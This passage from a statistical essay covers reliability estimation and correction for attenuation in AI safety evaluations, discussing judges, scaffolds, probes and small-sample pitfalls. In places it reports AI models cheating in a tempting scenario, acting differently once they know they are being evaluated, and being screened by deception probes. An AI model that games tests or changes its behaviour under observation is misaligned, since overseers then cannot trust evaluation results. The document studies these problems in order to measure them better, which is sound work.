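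The opposite mistake is to include a replicate that isn't interchangeable with the others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared wordings of the instructions for a multiple-choice knowledge test. Across four wordings, phrasing accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until they were cut off. Including this wording and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised phrasing's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format as well as the phrasing.

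Replicates should vary whatever the conclusion is meant to generalize over. A developer who will run one fixed test on every new model can rerun that test with new seeds. Someone who claims that behavioral evaluations in general predict misbehavior better than probes needs new wordings and scenarios for the evaluation, and newly built probes for the comparison. Correcting the evaluation for changes of wording but the probe only for changes of seed would be unfair, because the evaluation's replicates would differ more and it would therefore receive a larger upward correction.

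### From repeated scores to a reliability

Suppose an evaluator measures the percentage of scenarios in which each of five models takes a bad action, then rewords every scenario and measures again. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 24 | 17 |
| C | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| D | 18 | 30 | 24 |
| E | 25 | 27 | 26 |
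| Mean | 17 | 23 | 20 |

The correlation between the two columns of scores, 0.50, is the simplest estimate of either column's reliability. It works because two replicates share only their true scores, as the last section showed.

With more than two columns, evaluators use an *intraclass correlation*, which compares differences between models with the inconsistency that remains within them. For K replicates of each model, the version for ranking is

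intraclass correlation = (MSM − MSR) / (MSM + (K − 1) × MSR)

MSM is K times the variance of the models' averages, here 2 × 31.5 = 63. MSR measures the variation in scores that the models' averages and the wordings' averages don't explain. For example, Model B averages 17, and scores on the second wording average 3 points above the overall mean, so Model B's expected score on that wording is 20. Its actual score is 24, a remainder of 4. Dividing the sum of all ten squared remainders by (5 − 1) × (2 − 1) gives an MSR of 21. The intraclass correlation is therefore (63 − 21) / (63 + 21) = 0.50, the same as the simple correlation.

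The second wording also raises the average score by 6 points. This doesn't count as error above, because adding the same amount to every score keeps the models in the same order. It would matter if the evaluator had tested some models with one wording and the rest with the other. The variance of the true scores is (63 − 21) / 2 = 21, the unexplained variance is also 21, and the variance between wordings is 13.8. If differences between wordings count as error, the reliability falls to 21 / (21 + 21 + 13.8) = 0.38. This lower figure applies to studies that collect scores from several publications, each with its own prompts.

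An evaluator with only one run can split the scenarios into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Because each half is shorter than the full test, this correlation, r, underestimates the full test's reliability. The corrected estimate is 2r / (1 + r). The scenarios serve as the replicates here, so the estimate shows how much the models' ranking depends on which scenarios the test contains.

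### What averaging buys

The adjustment for half-tests is a case of the *Spearman–Brown formula*. Averaging K replicates leaves the variance of the true scores as it was and divides the error variance by K, provided that the errors are unrelated. If one replicate has reliability ρ, then

reliability of the average of K replicates = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If one replicate has a reliability of 0.50, two give 0.67, four give 0.80 and nine give 0.90. The gains shrink as reliability rises. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, a 50-question test has a reliability of 0.80, which rises to 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200.

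Averaging several runs raises the raw correlation with the outcome, whereas the full correction only estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error. The behavioral evaluation in the earlier example had a reliability of 0.50 and a correlation of 0.36 with later misbehavior, against 0.40 for the probe. If the evaluator ran it twice and averaged the results, the expected correlation would be 0.36 × √(0.67 / 0.50) = 0.42. Four runs would give 0.46. The probe's reliability is already 0.90, so averaging two readings would raise its correlation only to 0.41. A second run of the evaluation would therefore be enough to give the developer a better predictor than the probe.

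Anand tested whether averaging judges reduces error as fast as the formula predicts. He averaged scores within groups of two or three judges drawn from a panel of nine, then compared the remaining disagreement between groups with the prediction. The ratio of actual to predicted disagreement ranged from 0.93 to 1.11, with a median of 1.01. In a separate check against human experts' ratings of summarization systems, going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96 and the rank correlation with the experts from 0.60 to 0.71. The attenuation formula would have predicted a correlation of 0.69, although it is made for ordinary correlations.

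### Several sources of error at once

Spearman–Brown has room for only one kind of error. If an evaluator reruns the same wording ten times, the luck of sampling averages out, but any advantage that the wording gives to particular models stays in the score. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for tests with several graders and occasions, handles this by giving each source of error its own variance. For a test with W wordings and R runs of each,

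generalizability coefficient = M / (M + MW / W + E / (W × R))

M is the variance of the models' true scores. MW is the variance of the model-by-wording *interaction*, meaning the extra points a particular model gains or loses under a particular wording. E is the variance from run to run. A study that also varies judges adds a term for the model-by-judge interaction, divided by the number of judges.

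In the table of five models, M is 21 and the unexplained variance, also 21, combines MW and E, which no calculation can separate with only one run per wording. Suppose further runs showed MW to be 15 and E to be 6. Ten runs of a single wording would then give a coefficient of 21 / (21 + 15 + 0.6) = 0.57, and an unlimited number of runs would raise it only to 0.58. Ten wordings with one run each would also take ten runs, but would give 21 / (21 + 1.5 + 0.6) = 0.91. An evaluator who put the single-run coefficient of 0.50 into the Spearman–Brown formula and then ran one wording ten times would expect 0.91 but get 0.57.

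The same arithmetic limits tests that rely on a single judge, because adding questions does not shrink the model-by-judge term. Anand measured this limit with about 350,000 judgments of answer quality for 42 systems (14 models with three prompt setups each). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the reliability of a single judge could not exceed 0.60 when the judge was drawn from his full panel of nine, which included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.80. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, raised the limit to 0.99 on a smaller set of 11 systems, but introduced a bias toward whichever answer came first. A reliability figure for judged scores is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which judges it covers and what they were asked to do.

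### Why reliability depends on which models are compared

Suppose an evaluation's scores have random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Among a varied group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 9) = 0.92. Among closely related models, such as successive versions of one model, the true scores might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, which gives a reliability of 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31. Although the test is the same, a true correlation of 0.64 with a perfectly measured outcome would appear as 0.61 in the varied group and 0.36 among the related models.

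Anand's data show a drop of this kind. On a question set he built to tell systems apart, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores across all the systems tested, but 1.9% among ten current frontier models. Developers choosing between release candidates are comparing closely related models, so a reliability estimated from a public leaderboard with models of all sizes and ages will usually be too high for them.

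The 3 points of error in the example are the *standard error* of a single model's score, or how far the score would typically move from one repetition to the next. It is the same in both groups. An evaluator can estimate it by testing one model many times, but needs several models to estimate reliability. Reliability can therefore be low even when the standard error is small, or high even when it is large.

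The two quantities are linked:

reliability = 1 − (standard error)² / variance of the observed scores

This lets a developer use the standard error from one group of models to calculate the reliability in another. If the scores in the new group have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard error is still 3, the reliability is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. The shortcut is risky when rates of misbehavior differ a lot between the groups, because the standard error of a rate depends on the rate. With 100 freshly drawn scenarios, the standard error is 5 points for a model that misbehaves half the time and 1 point for one that misbehaves 1% of the time. When rates are very low, every model may score zero in every repetition, and the test then can't distinguish between them.

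*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety audits, shows how easily a standard error can come out too small. The researchers had one model question another across eight Norwegian-language scenarios, and a judge scored the conversations for a total from 0 to 100. They ran each audit ten times and asked how far the average of fewer runs would typically be from the average of all ten. For models with normal safety training, the gap shrank from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and they concluded that scores settle to within about a point.

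But the average of nine runs was bound to be close to the average of ten, because the nine were among the ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by only one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, so a typical distance of 8.3 points becomes 0.9. Reliability depends on how far the ten-run average typically falls from the long-run average. If the runs are independent, that distance is about 2.8 points, compared with about 8.7 for a single run. This is small enough to detect the largest of the differences between models that Gautam and colleagues want to measure, which range from 5 to 20 points, but not comfortably the smallest.

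### How much refusals vary from run to run

A single run of a safety test can give a misleading result for an individual prompt. In Larsen's full design, each model answered every request twenty times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the request's most common label 92.5% of the time. Most of the instability was in requests where the right answer is debatable. By Larsen's measure, 89% of requests involving copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of those about self-harm.

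These figures give lower limits on two reliabilities. The first is the reliability of a single answer as a measure of how readily Llama refuses one request rather than another. On average, 94.4% of Llama's twenty answers to a request had the same label, so the variance from resampling is at most about 0.06. The total variance in whether an answer was a refusal is 0.16, so the reliability is at least 0.64.

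The same randomness hardly matters when the unit is the model, because random changes on 876 requests largely cancel. A model's overall refusal rate would move by less than a point from one pass to the next, while the four models' rates ranged from 78.5% to 92.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. This gives a reliability of at least 0.98 with respect to seed and temperature. Most of the spread comes from Qwen3 8B, and without it the lower bound falls to about 0.7. Larsen's conclusion that evaluators shouldn't rely on one answer per prompt is right for anyone studying prompts, but a single run of a long test can rank sufficiently different models very consistently.

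The case for repeated runs is stronger when tests are short and failures are rare. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several models about 90 safety prompts, first three times each at temperature zero and then many more times at several temperatures. Models that scored similarly over three runs had quite different failure rates when they were run more times. Some of that difference may come from the higher temperatures rather than the extra runs, since a model's true failure rate can depend on temperature.

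### Judges as a source of error

Messing's decomposition of a safety benchmark suggests that judges can matter far more than seeds. He took 141 answers by four leading models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazards such as hate speech and violent crime. Three language models judged every answer repeatedly, under several wordings of the judging instructions. Messing then estimated how much each source contributed to the uncertainty in the overall share of safe answers:

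- differences in strictness between judges contributed 43.8%;
- differences between answers within a hazard category contributed 20.8%;
- judges' disagreements about particular answers contributed 16.7%;
- judges' differing reactions to the wording of their instructions contributed 12.4%;
- repeated judgments under identical conditions contributed less than 0.5%.

Most published margins of error reflect only the number of test items. In Messing's safety example and another on political ideology, such standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Adding items makes this worse, because the reported margin keeps shrinking while the error from relying on one judge remains. In his analysis of a large set of human votes on chatbot answers, 95% confidence intervals based on 2,000 comparisons contained the right value only 78% of the time. Using three judges and three wordings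 on the safety benchmark would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. Running every combination, with eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% for 120 times the original cost.

These percentages are the wrong input for the correction for attenuation because they describe the error in one average over all four models, whereas reliability concerns differences between models. A strict judge who marks every model down by the same amount contributes to the 43.8% but does not change their ranking. Messing also kept the models' answers fixed, so his figures exclude the variation from asking the models again.

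Gautam and colleagues reach a similar view of judges with a design better suited to comparing models. They varied the model under audit, the model asking the questions and the judge. The model under audit had the largest effect on scores, and the effects of the questioner and the judge were too similar to rank. They argue that judges differ mostly in overall strictness, which cancels out when one subtracts one model's score from another's. The questioner's effect does not cancel out, because stronger questioners change how far apart the models score. For a red-team score, this suggests that repeating the test with other attackers is more informative than scoring the same transcripts again.

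### Scaffolds and combined safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the most direct estimate of how reliably a general safety score ranks models. The study tested six leading models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user, and refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers in total. One scaffold had the model reason and act in alternating steps, another used several cooperating agents, and the third split each task among workers and combined their results.

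Gringras then calculated a generalizability coefficient for the average over all four benchmarks and all four ways of running the model. It treats both as replicates, so it measures how well the models' ranking would hold with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same sort. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The calculation used only five models because Gemini 3 Pro lacked valid results on one benchmark. With a reliability of 0.251, the observed correlation between a combined score and an outcome would be half the true correlation. It would be 94% of the true correlation at the top of the interval. At the bottom, the score would contain no reliable differences between models, so there would be no correlation to correct.

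The estimate also varies a lot with the data and method. It is 0.58 without the flattery benchmark, 0.37 with a different method that keeps all six models, and 0 with the data before exclusions. Gringras projects that even a much larger test, with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds, would reach only 0.51.

More than half of the random variance (58.8%) came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. This counts as error only if all four benchmarks are supposed to measure safety as a single trait. A model that rarely flatters users but often refuses harmless requests may be showing two stable traits, and averaging them hides both. The low coefficient is therefore good evidence against using a single combined score to predict misbehavior, but it doesn't show that a score for flattery alone would be unreliable.

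Scaffolds had little effect on average but sometimes a large effect on individual models. On the flattery benchmark, the scaffold that splits up tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras traces much of this scaffold's effect to a change in format, because it often dropped the multiple-choice options before passing a question to the workers. In a separate experiment on five benchmarks, asking the same questions with or without answer options changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on four of them and had no clear effect on the fifth, a test of factual recall. A developer who measures a signal in one format and the outcome in another may therefore find a weaker correlation between them, and rerunning the same tests would not reveal the cause.

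Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show how much reliability depends on what is being ranked. They analyzed 29,923 task attempts from nine public benchmarks of AI agents, covering 54 models (counting different reasoning settings separately) and 13 scaffolds. These benchmarks measure ability, not misbehavior, but the statistics are the same. Across the benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves.

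The gap arises because a model's advantage with a particular scaffold counts as true score when ranking combinations, but as error when ranking models. If a signal's true correlation with some outcome were 0.60, the correlation measured with one of these benchmarks would be at least 0.58 across combinations, but anywhere from 0.23 to 0.55 across models. The higher reliabilities apply to a company that will deploy the exact combination it tested, but not to a customer who will put the model into different software.

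Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097 on any benchmark, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The single-benchmark figures are rough because most benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, agreement between rankings from different scaffolds was 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

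Hardy and colleagues also checked whether separating models from scaffolds improves prediction. They summarized the nine benchmarks in two ways, with a plain average and with an estimate of each model's strength that adjusts for scaffolds and benchmarks, and used each summary to predict the ranking on four other benchmarks. The adjusted estimate did better on all four, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the plain average. However, each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and the intervals overlap.

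### Probes

Since a finished probe rereads the same text almost identically, the more useful replicates are newly built probes.

Changing only the random seed used to train a probe has little effect on its performance on data similar to the training data. *SpanUQ* (2026) trained a probe to detect uncertain passages, using five seeds on each of several models, and the standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds was at most 0.017. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which used probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, the standard deviation was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that the best seed beat the median seed by 0.011 on average, about a tenth of the difference between the paper's best probe design and a simple linear probe.

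Seeds matter more when a probe has to work on data unlike its training set, as a probe for misbehavior in deployment usually must. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a standard deviation of about 0.20 for two models when a probe trained on one dataset was tested on another. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one probe's performance score varied by 0.10 across seeds when it was tested on a new kind of task. When the score was averaged over three datasets, the variation fell to 0.05, roughly as expected if the errors were independent.

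The instructions used to build the probe matter most. Natarajan and colleagues traced 70.6% of the variance in their deception probes' AUROC to the pair of instructions used in training, 2.7% to the layer of the model, 2.5% to the training dataset and 0.6% to the choice of words to read. In a second analysis with another training dataset, the instructions accounted for 71.0% and the layer for 5.8%. A developer who retrains a probe with new seeds and new facts but always uses the same instructions would miss most of the variation.

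Retraining a probe can also shift its readings without changing what it detects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) started with a probe for true and false statements and trained a new version on each of 30 models fine-tuned to play a character. The new probes pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with an average similarity of about 0.97 out of 1. Yet switching from the original probe to a new one lowered the average reading by 0.395, a larger change than the 0.320 from switching between the original model and a fine-tuned one. Such shifts look like differences between models when each model has its own probe, but they cancel when all the models share one.

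Almost all of these measurements describe how a probe's *performance* varies, but the correction requires knowing how its *readings* vary across the units being compared. Two probes can have the same AUROC and still flag different transcripts as suspicious. The right experiment would be to build several probes with different instructions, apply all of them to the same models or transcripts, and calculate an intraclass correlation from the readings. Correcting an AUROC would require calculating this correlation separately for the good and the bad cases.

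Such experiments are rare. One that compares models, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), examines a common way to measure whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers collect activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that resemble ordinary use, then treat the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents awareness of tests. Directions built from different phrasings agreed far less than directions built from two halves of the data with one phrasing. The ranking of the models also changed with the phrasing, so repairing the comparison takes more phrasings rather than more test items.

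In the comparison of the probe and the behavioral evaluation, the probe's reliability of 0.90 is plausible for one finished probe reading new text. At that reliability, the evaluation overtakes the probe after the full correction. But if the developer is deciding which *method* to invest in, the replicates should be probes built from different instructions, and their reliability could be much lower. By the break-even rule, the probe keeps its lead if their reliability is below 0.62.

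## When the correction itself goes wrong

In the three-signal example, the reliabilities were given. In a real study, researchers must estimate them, usually from a few repeated runs, and then divide by the estimates. If an estimate is too high, the correction is too small, which does limited harm, but an estimate that is too low can produce a corrected correlation of almost any size.

### Dividing by a badly estimated reliability

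Li and Ni used all 50,000 training images to get their corrected correlation of 0.88 between two difficulty scores. They also tried the textbook correction separately within each of the 100 image classes, with about 500 images per class and two training runs. The corrected correlation was above one in 70 of the classes. The largest was about 24,000, because Li and Ni had to replace any product of reliabilities that was zero or negative with a tiny positive number.

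A true reliability can't be negative, but an estimate can. For the average of several replicates, one common estimate is

estimated reliability = 1 − (disagreement within units / differences between units)

Both quantities are mean squares, scaled so that they would be equal on average if every unit had the same true score. When true scores differ little, chance can make the first larger than the second, which makes the estimate negative. Li and Ni's lowest estimate was −0.06. Small positive estimates can also push the corrected correlation above one, which is impossible for a true correlation. This happens whenever the product of the two reliability estimates is positive but smaller than the square of the observed correlation. For example, if both reliabilities are estimated at 0.35, an observed correlation of 0.36 is corrected to about 1.03.

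*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which corrects correlations among questionnaire scales in human data, sets any corrected value beyond ±1 to ±1. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent truth, instead takes a corrected value above one as a sign that the data violate the formula's assumptions. Violated assumptions are one possible cause, but Li and Ni also got impossible values from simulated data in which the assumptions held. With 50 units and reliabilities of 0.1, the textbook formula exceeded one in more than 60% of runs. A researcher therefore can't tell from an impossible value whether the assumptions failed or the reliabilities were just badly estimated.

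Computing the correlation from one set of training runs and the reliabilities from another makes their chance errors independent. Li and Ni prove that the corrected correlation still has infinite mean squared error, even among cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive.

The proof depends on estimated reliabilities just above zero, because the square of the corrected correlation contains one divided by the estimated reliability. Suppose the estimate is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a short range above zero. It falls between 0.02 and 0.04 half as often as between 0.04 and 0.08, but the squared corrected correlation is about twice as large there, so the two ranges add about the same amount to its average. The range from 0.01 to 0.02 adds that amount again, as does every further halving, so the average is infinite. The proof does not require normally distributed noise.

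A correction can have an infinite average and still give good results in nearly every study. The chance of an estimate close to zero shrinks exponentially as the number of units grows, so the textbook formula is safe with thousands of units and decent reliability. It is dangerous in small studies of noisy signals, where people most want a correction.

### Correcting only when the data allow it

Li and Ni's remedy starts by testing, for each reliability, whether the units differ by more than replicate noise alone would plausibly produce. If either reliability fails at the 10% level, the researcher reports the raw correlation and says that no correction was possible. If both pass, the researcher divides by an upper bound for each reliability, which is at or above the true reliability 90% of the time when the noise is normal. The result can't be infinite, because a reliability near zero never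 passes the test. With 50 units and three replicates, the correction multiplies the raw correlation by at most 2.12.

Li and Ni compared this rule with the alternatives in simulated studies where the true correlation was 0.4 and the average of three replicates had a reliability of only 0.2 for both measurements. The table gives the mean squared error of each approach.

| Units | No correction | Textbook correction, cut back to ±1 | Li and Ni's rule | Runs the rule left uncorrected |
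|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

With 50 units, the rule does no better than leaving the correlation uncorrected, and cutting impossible values back to ±1 is more than four times worse than either. With 500 units, the rule more than halves the squared error, from 0.105 to 0.048, and the typical error falls from about 0.32 to 0.22.

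The raw correlation ties in the small studies, but it is still a poor estimate there, averaging about 0.08 when the true correlation is 0.4. The rule returns the raw correlation because the data contain too little information to improve on it. More replicates would help more than any formula. Taking four times as many would raise the reliability from 0.2 to 0.5. In Li and Ni's simulations with 50 units, the squared error of the raw correlation is 0.12 at the lower reliability and 0.06 at the higher one. Applying the rule at the higher reliability reduces the error only to 0.055.

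A study of transcripts can easily reach 500 units, but a study that compares models almost never can. With 20 models and three replicates, an estimated reliability has to exceed 0.38 to pass the test. Suppose the figures in the three-signal example came from a study of that size. The red-team score's reliability of 0.36 would fail, so its correlation would stay uncorrected at 0.30. The behavioral evaluation's reliability of 0.50 would pass, but the correction would use the upper bounds on reliability, which are 0.71 for the evaluation and 0.79 for the outcome. The corrected correlations would then be 0.48 for the evaluation and 0.46 for the probe, compared with 0.64 and 0.53 under the full correction.

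Ranking the three signals on these new numbers would be a mistake. The red-team score's 0.30 is a raw correlation, while the other two are corrected, so it comes last partly because nobody could measure its noise. Li and Ni designed the rule to keep a single estimate from going badly wrong, and using it to compare signals tends to penalize the noisiest one. From these 20 models, we can conclude only that the evaluation and the probe are too close to separate and that the red-team score's rank is unknown.

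With only five models, the correction is nearly useless because reliability can't be estimated precisely. If three replicates of each model gave an estimated reliability of 0.80, the 80% interval for the true value would run from 0.48 to 0.95, and a 95% interval would be wider.

### Errors that the signal and the outcome share

The attenuation formula holds only if the signal's errors are unrelated to the outcome's. If they are correlated, the observed correlation gains a second term:

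observed r = true r × √(signal reliability × outcome reliability) + error correlation × √((1 − signal reliability) × (1 − outcome reliability))

If the true correlation is 0.3, both reliabilities are 0.5 and the errors correlate at 0.4, noise reduces the true correlation to 0.15 and the shared error adds 0.20, so the observed correlation is 0.35. The full correction divides this by 0.5 and gives 0.70, more than twice the true value. The raw figure was nearly right because the two effects happened to roughly cancel, and the correction reversed only the effect of noise.

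Dividing both terms by the ceiling shows how much the correction adds to the true correlation:

corrected r = true r + error correlation × √((1 − signal reliability)(1 − outcome reliability) / (signal reliability × outcome reliability))

The square root is 0.11 when both reliabilities are 0.9, 1 when they are 0.5 and 4 when they are 0.2. Shared error therefore distorts the results most for noisy signals, which are also the ones that rise in the ranking after correction. In the three-signal example, correction moved the evaluation ahead of the probe, with a lead of 0.11. If the evaluation shares errors with the outcome and the probe does not, an error correlation of 0.15 is enough to account for the whole lead.

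Errors can also be correlated in the opposite direction. *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) explains that the observed correlation rises if the error correlation has the same sign as the true one and falls if it has the opposite sign. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, give a laboratory example of each kind of error correlation. A mistake in preparing a blood sample shifts the measurements of every substance in it in the same direction. When software divides an overlapping peak between two substances, overestimating one means underestimating the other. They add that collecting more samples does not make such errors cancel.

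Work on AI misbehavior has counterparts to both. A judge model that must file each bad transcript under exactly one category will undercount one category whenever it overcounts another. The more common danger is positive, and it can arise in several ways:

- One judge grades both the signal and the outcome. If it reads a particular model's blunt style as hostile, that model's evaluation score and its misbehavior count both go up.
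- The signal and the outcome use the same prompts, or even the same transcripts. A wording that happens to trip up one model then raises both of its numbers, and an unlucky batch of samples does the same.
- Developers train a probe on labels from the judge that also labels the outcome. The probe can learn the judge's mistakes along with the misbehavior, and testing it on new transcripts won't expose this if the judge makes the same kind of mistake on those.

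In Li and Ni's image data, the errors in the two difficulty scores correlated 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. In their simulation with an error correlation of 0.3, a single-run reliability of 0.5 and two runs averaged, the corrected correlation was 0.15 too high. The excess halved each time they doubled the number of runs, because averaging shrinks the errors themselves. The effect was much smaller in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, whose measurements of two models agreed only 0.035 more when they used the same sampled sentences than when they used different ones. Measurements of these two models were the most reliable in the set, and the formula predicts little inflation when reliability is high.

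### Computing the correlation across separate replicates

The simplest defense is to take the signal from one replicate and the outcome from another. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of gene activity in yeast, starts with an estimate that pairs the first replicates of two measurements and the second replicates of both, then extends it to use all four pairings. If the first signal and outcome readings come from one run and the second readings come from another, a researcher should drop the two same-run pairings and keep only those that match a signal from one run with an outcome from the other.

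Li and Ni use simulated moving objects to show how much this can matter. They tested whether a step in one direction tends to be followed by another in the same direction. An error in one recorded position makes the step before it look too long and the step after it too short, so steady movement looks like constant reversal. Estimates from a single recording were off by 0.44 on average. Dividing by a reliability cannot remove this error, because it is added to the estimate. Comparing each step in one recording with the next step in a second recording, and then correcting for noise, reduced the average error to 0.0007.

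A developer could make the same mistake when checking whether models that improved from version one to version two kept improving in version three. If the developer calculates both changes from the same measurement of version two, a score that is too high by chance makes the first change look better and the second look worse. The developer can avoid this by measuring version two twice and using a different score for each change.

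Separate replicates remove only the errors that differ between them. If the same judge grades every run, its bias against one model's style affects both halves of a crossed pair. The developer needs a different judge for the outcome, and different prompts if the prompts overlap. If that is impossible, the developer may be able to estimate the error correlation from repeated measurements, subtract the second term of the formula and then divide. In the example, (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.5 recovers the true 0.30. But this requires an accurate estimate of the error correlation, from data that may already be too limited to estimate the reliabilities.

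### Errors that come back every time

When evaluators estimate reliability by repeating a measurement, anything that recurs counts as true score. If a model misunderstands the purpose of a test on every run, the misunderstanding makes the test look more reliable.

OpenAI measured something similar in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied how agents on long tasks respond when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. The study compared each model's success rate in safety evaluations with its success rate on comparable decisions in production (real use). All six models did worse in the evaluations. The tests therefore made the models look less safe than they were, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they know someone is testing them.

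The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. That pattern comes from only six models, so the experiment that followed is better evidence. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated produced no significant change, but telling it the evaluation's correct objective or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model's belief about the purpose of a test can therefore change its score. The experiment doesn't show that such beliefs explain the whole gap, since evaluations and production may differ in other ways.

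A gap of the same size in every model would not change the correlations, because it would lower all the scores equally, but gaps that differ between models do. Suppose that across a group of models, differences in production behavior contribute 9 to the variance of an evaluation's scores, unrelated differences in how models misread the test contribute 7, and random error contributes 4. The reliability is 16/20, or 0.80. The evaluation's correlation with perfectly measured production behavior is 0.67, and correcting for random error raises it to 0.75. The corrected figure is right for this evaluation averaged over unlimited repetitions, but it understates what an evaluation could achieve if the models did not misread it.

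When the outcome is a second evaluation, the corrected correlation can instead overstate how well a signal predicts behavior in production. If the same models misread both tests in the same way, the two sets of true scores can match perfectly, and the corrected correlation will be 1 even though each evaluation correlates only 0.75 with production. A developer who checks signals against other evaluations could therefore pick the signal that best predicts how models misread tests.

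No general adjustment is available because the direction of the error varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two closely related Claude models in a scenario that tempts an agent to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This doubled the gap between the models from 23 percentage points to 46. This was a quick test of one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it conflicts with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that such announcements make no significant difference, and the most likely explanation is that models differ.

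To adjust scores for evaluation awareness, an evaluator needs to know which way awareness shifted each model's choices and by how much, not just how often the model noticed the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with matched production decisions provides this kind of information, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test and production behavior directly.

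### Alternatives to plugging in estimates

When random error is the main problem, an interval is more informative than a corrected value alone. The standard Hunter–Schmidt interval treats the reliabilities as exact. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, adds the uncertainty in the reliabilities:

(standard error of corrected r)² = (standard error of observed r)² / (signal reliability × outcome reliability) + (corrected r)² / 4 × (sum of the two squared relative errors)

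The relative error of a reliability is its standard error divided by the reliability itself.

The second term matters more in some studies than in others. Suppose a developer computes the evaluation's correlation of 0.36 across 5,000 transcripts but estimates the reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.64 from only 100 of them, with two replicates of each. The margin of error around the corrected correlation of 0.64 is 0.04 if the developer treats the reliabilities as exact and 0.15 after including their uncertainty. With 20 models and three replicates, the two margins are 0.69 and 0.75. The larger margin gives an interval from −0.11 to the maximum of 1, and better reliability estimates would barely narrow it because nearly all of its width comes from having only 20 models.

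Moss's interval assumes that scores are normally distributed. When he simulated heavier-tailed scores with a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.6, his nominal 95% interval contained the true correlation 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 52% to 82% for the standard interval. He advises checking that scores don't cluster in the lowest category, as misbehavior rates often do.

Confidence intervals that maintain their coverage in small samples tend to be very wide. Moss (2019) proposed one with guaranteed coverage in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*. In a later survey, *Correction for attenuation*, Moss described it as "extremely conservative and basically useless". Li and Ni tried another, which contained the true value more often than its stated confidence level. At a reliability of 0.2, its average width was 1.9, and the full range of a correlation, from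 −1 to 1, is only 2.

If the raw data are available, Moss recommends a latent-variable model or the bootstrap, in which the researcher redraws the units at random many times and repeats the whole calculation. The bootstrap suits a comparison of signals because both corrected correlations change each time the developer redraws the models, and the spread of the difference between them shows whether the ranking is secure. It also reveals when the correction is unstable. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a study of language-model judges, one version of the correction gave values above one in 42% of resamples for peer reviews, where one reliability was low.

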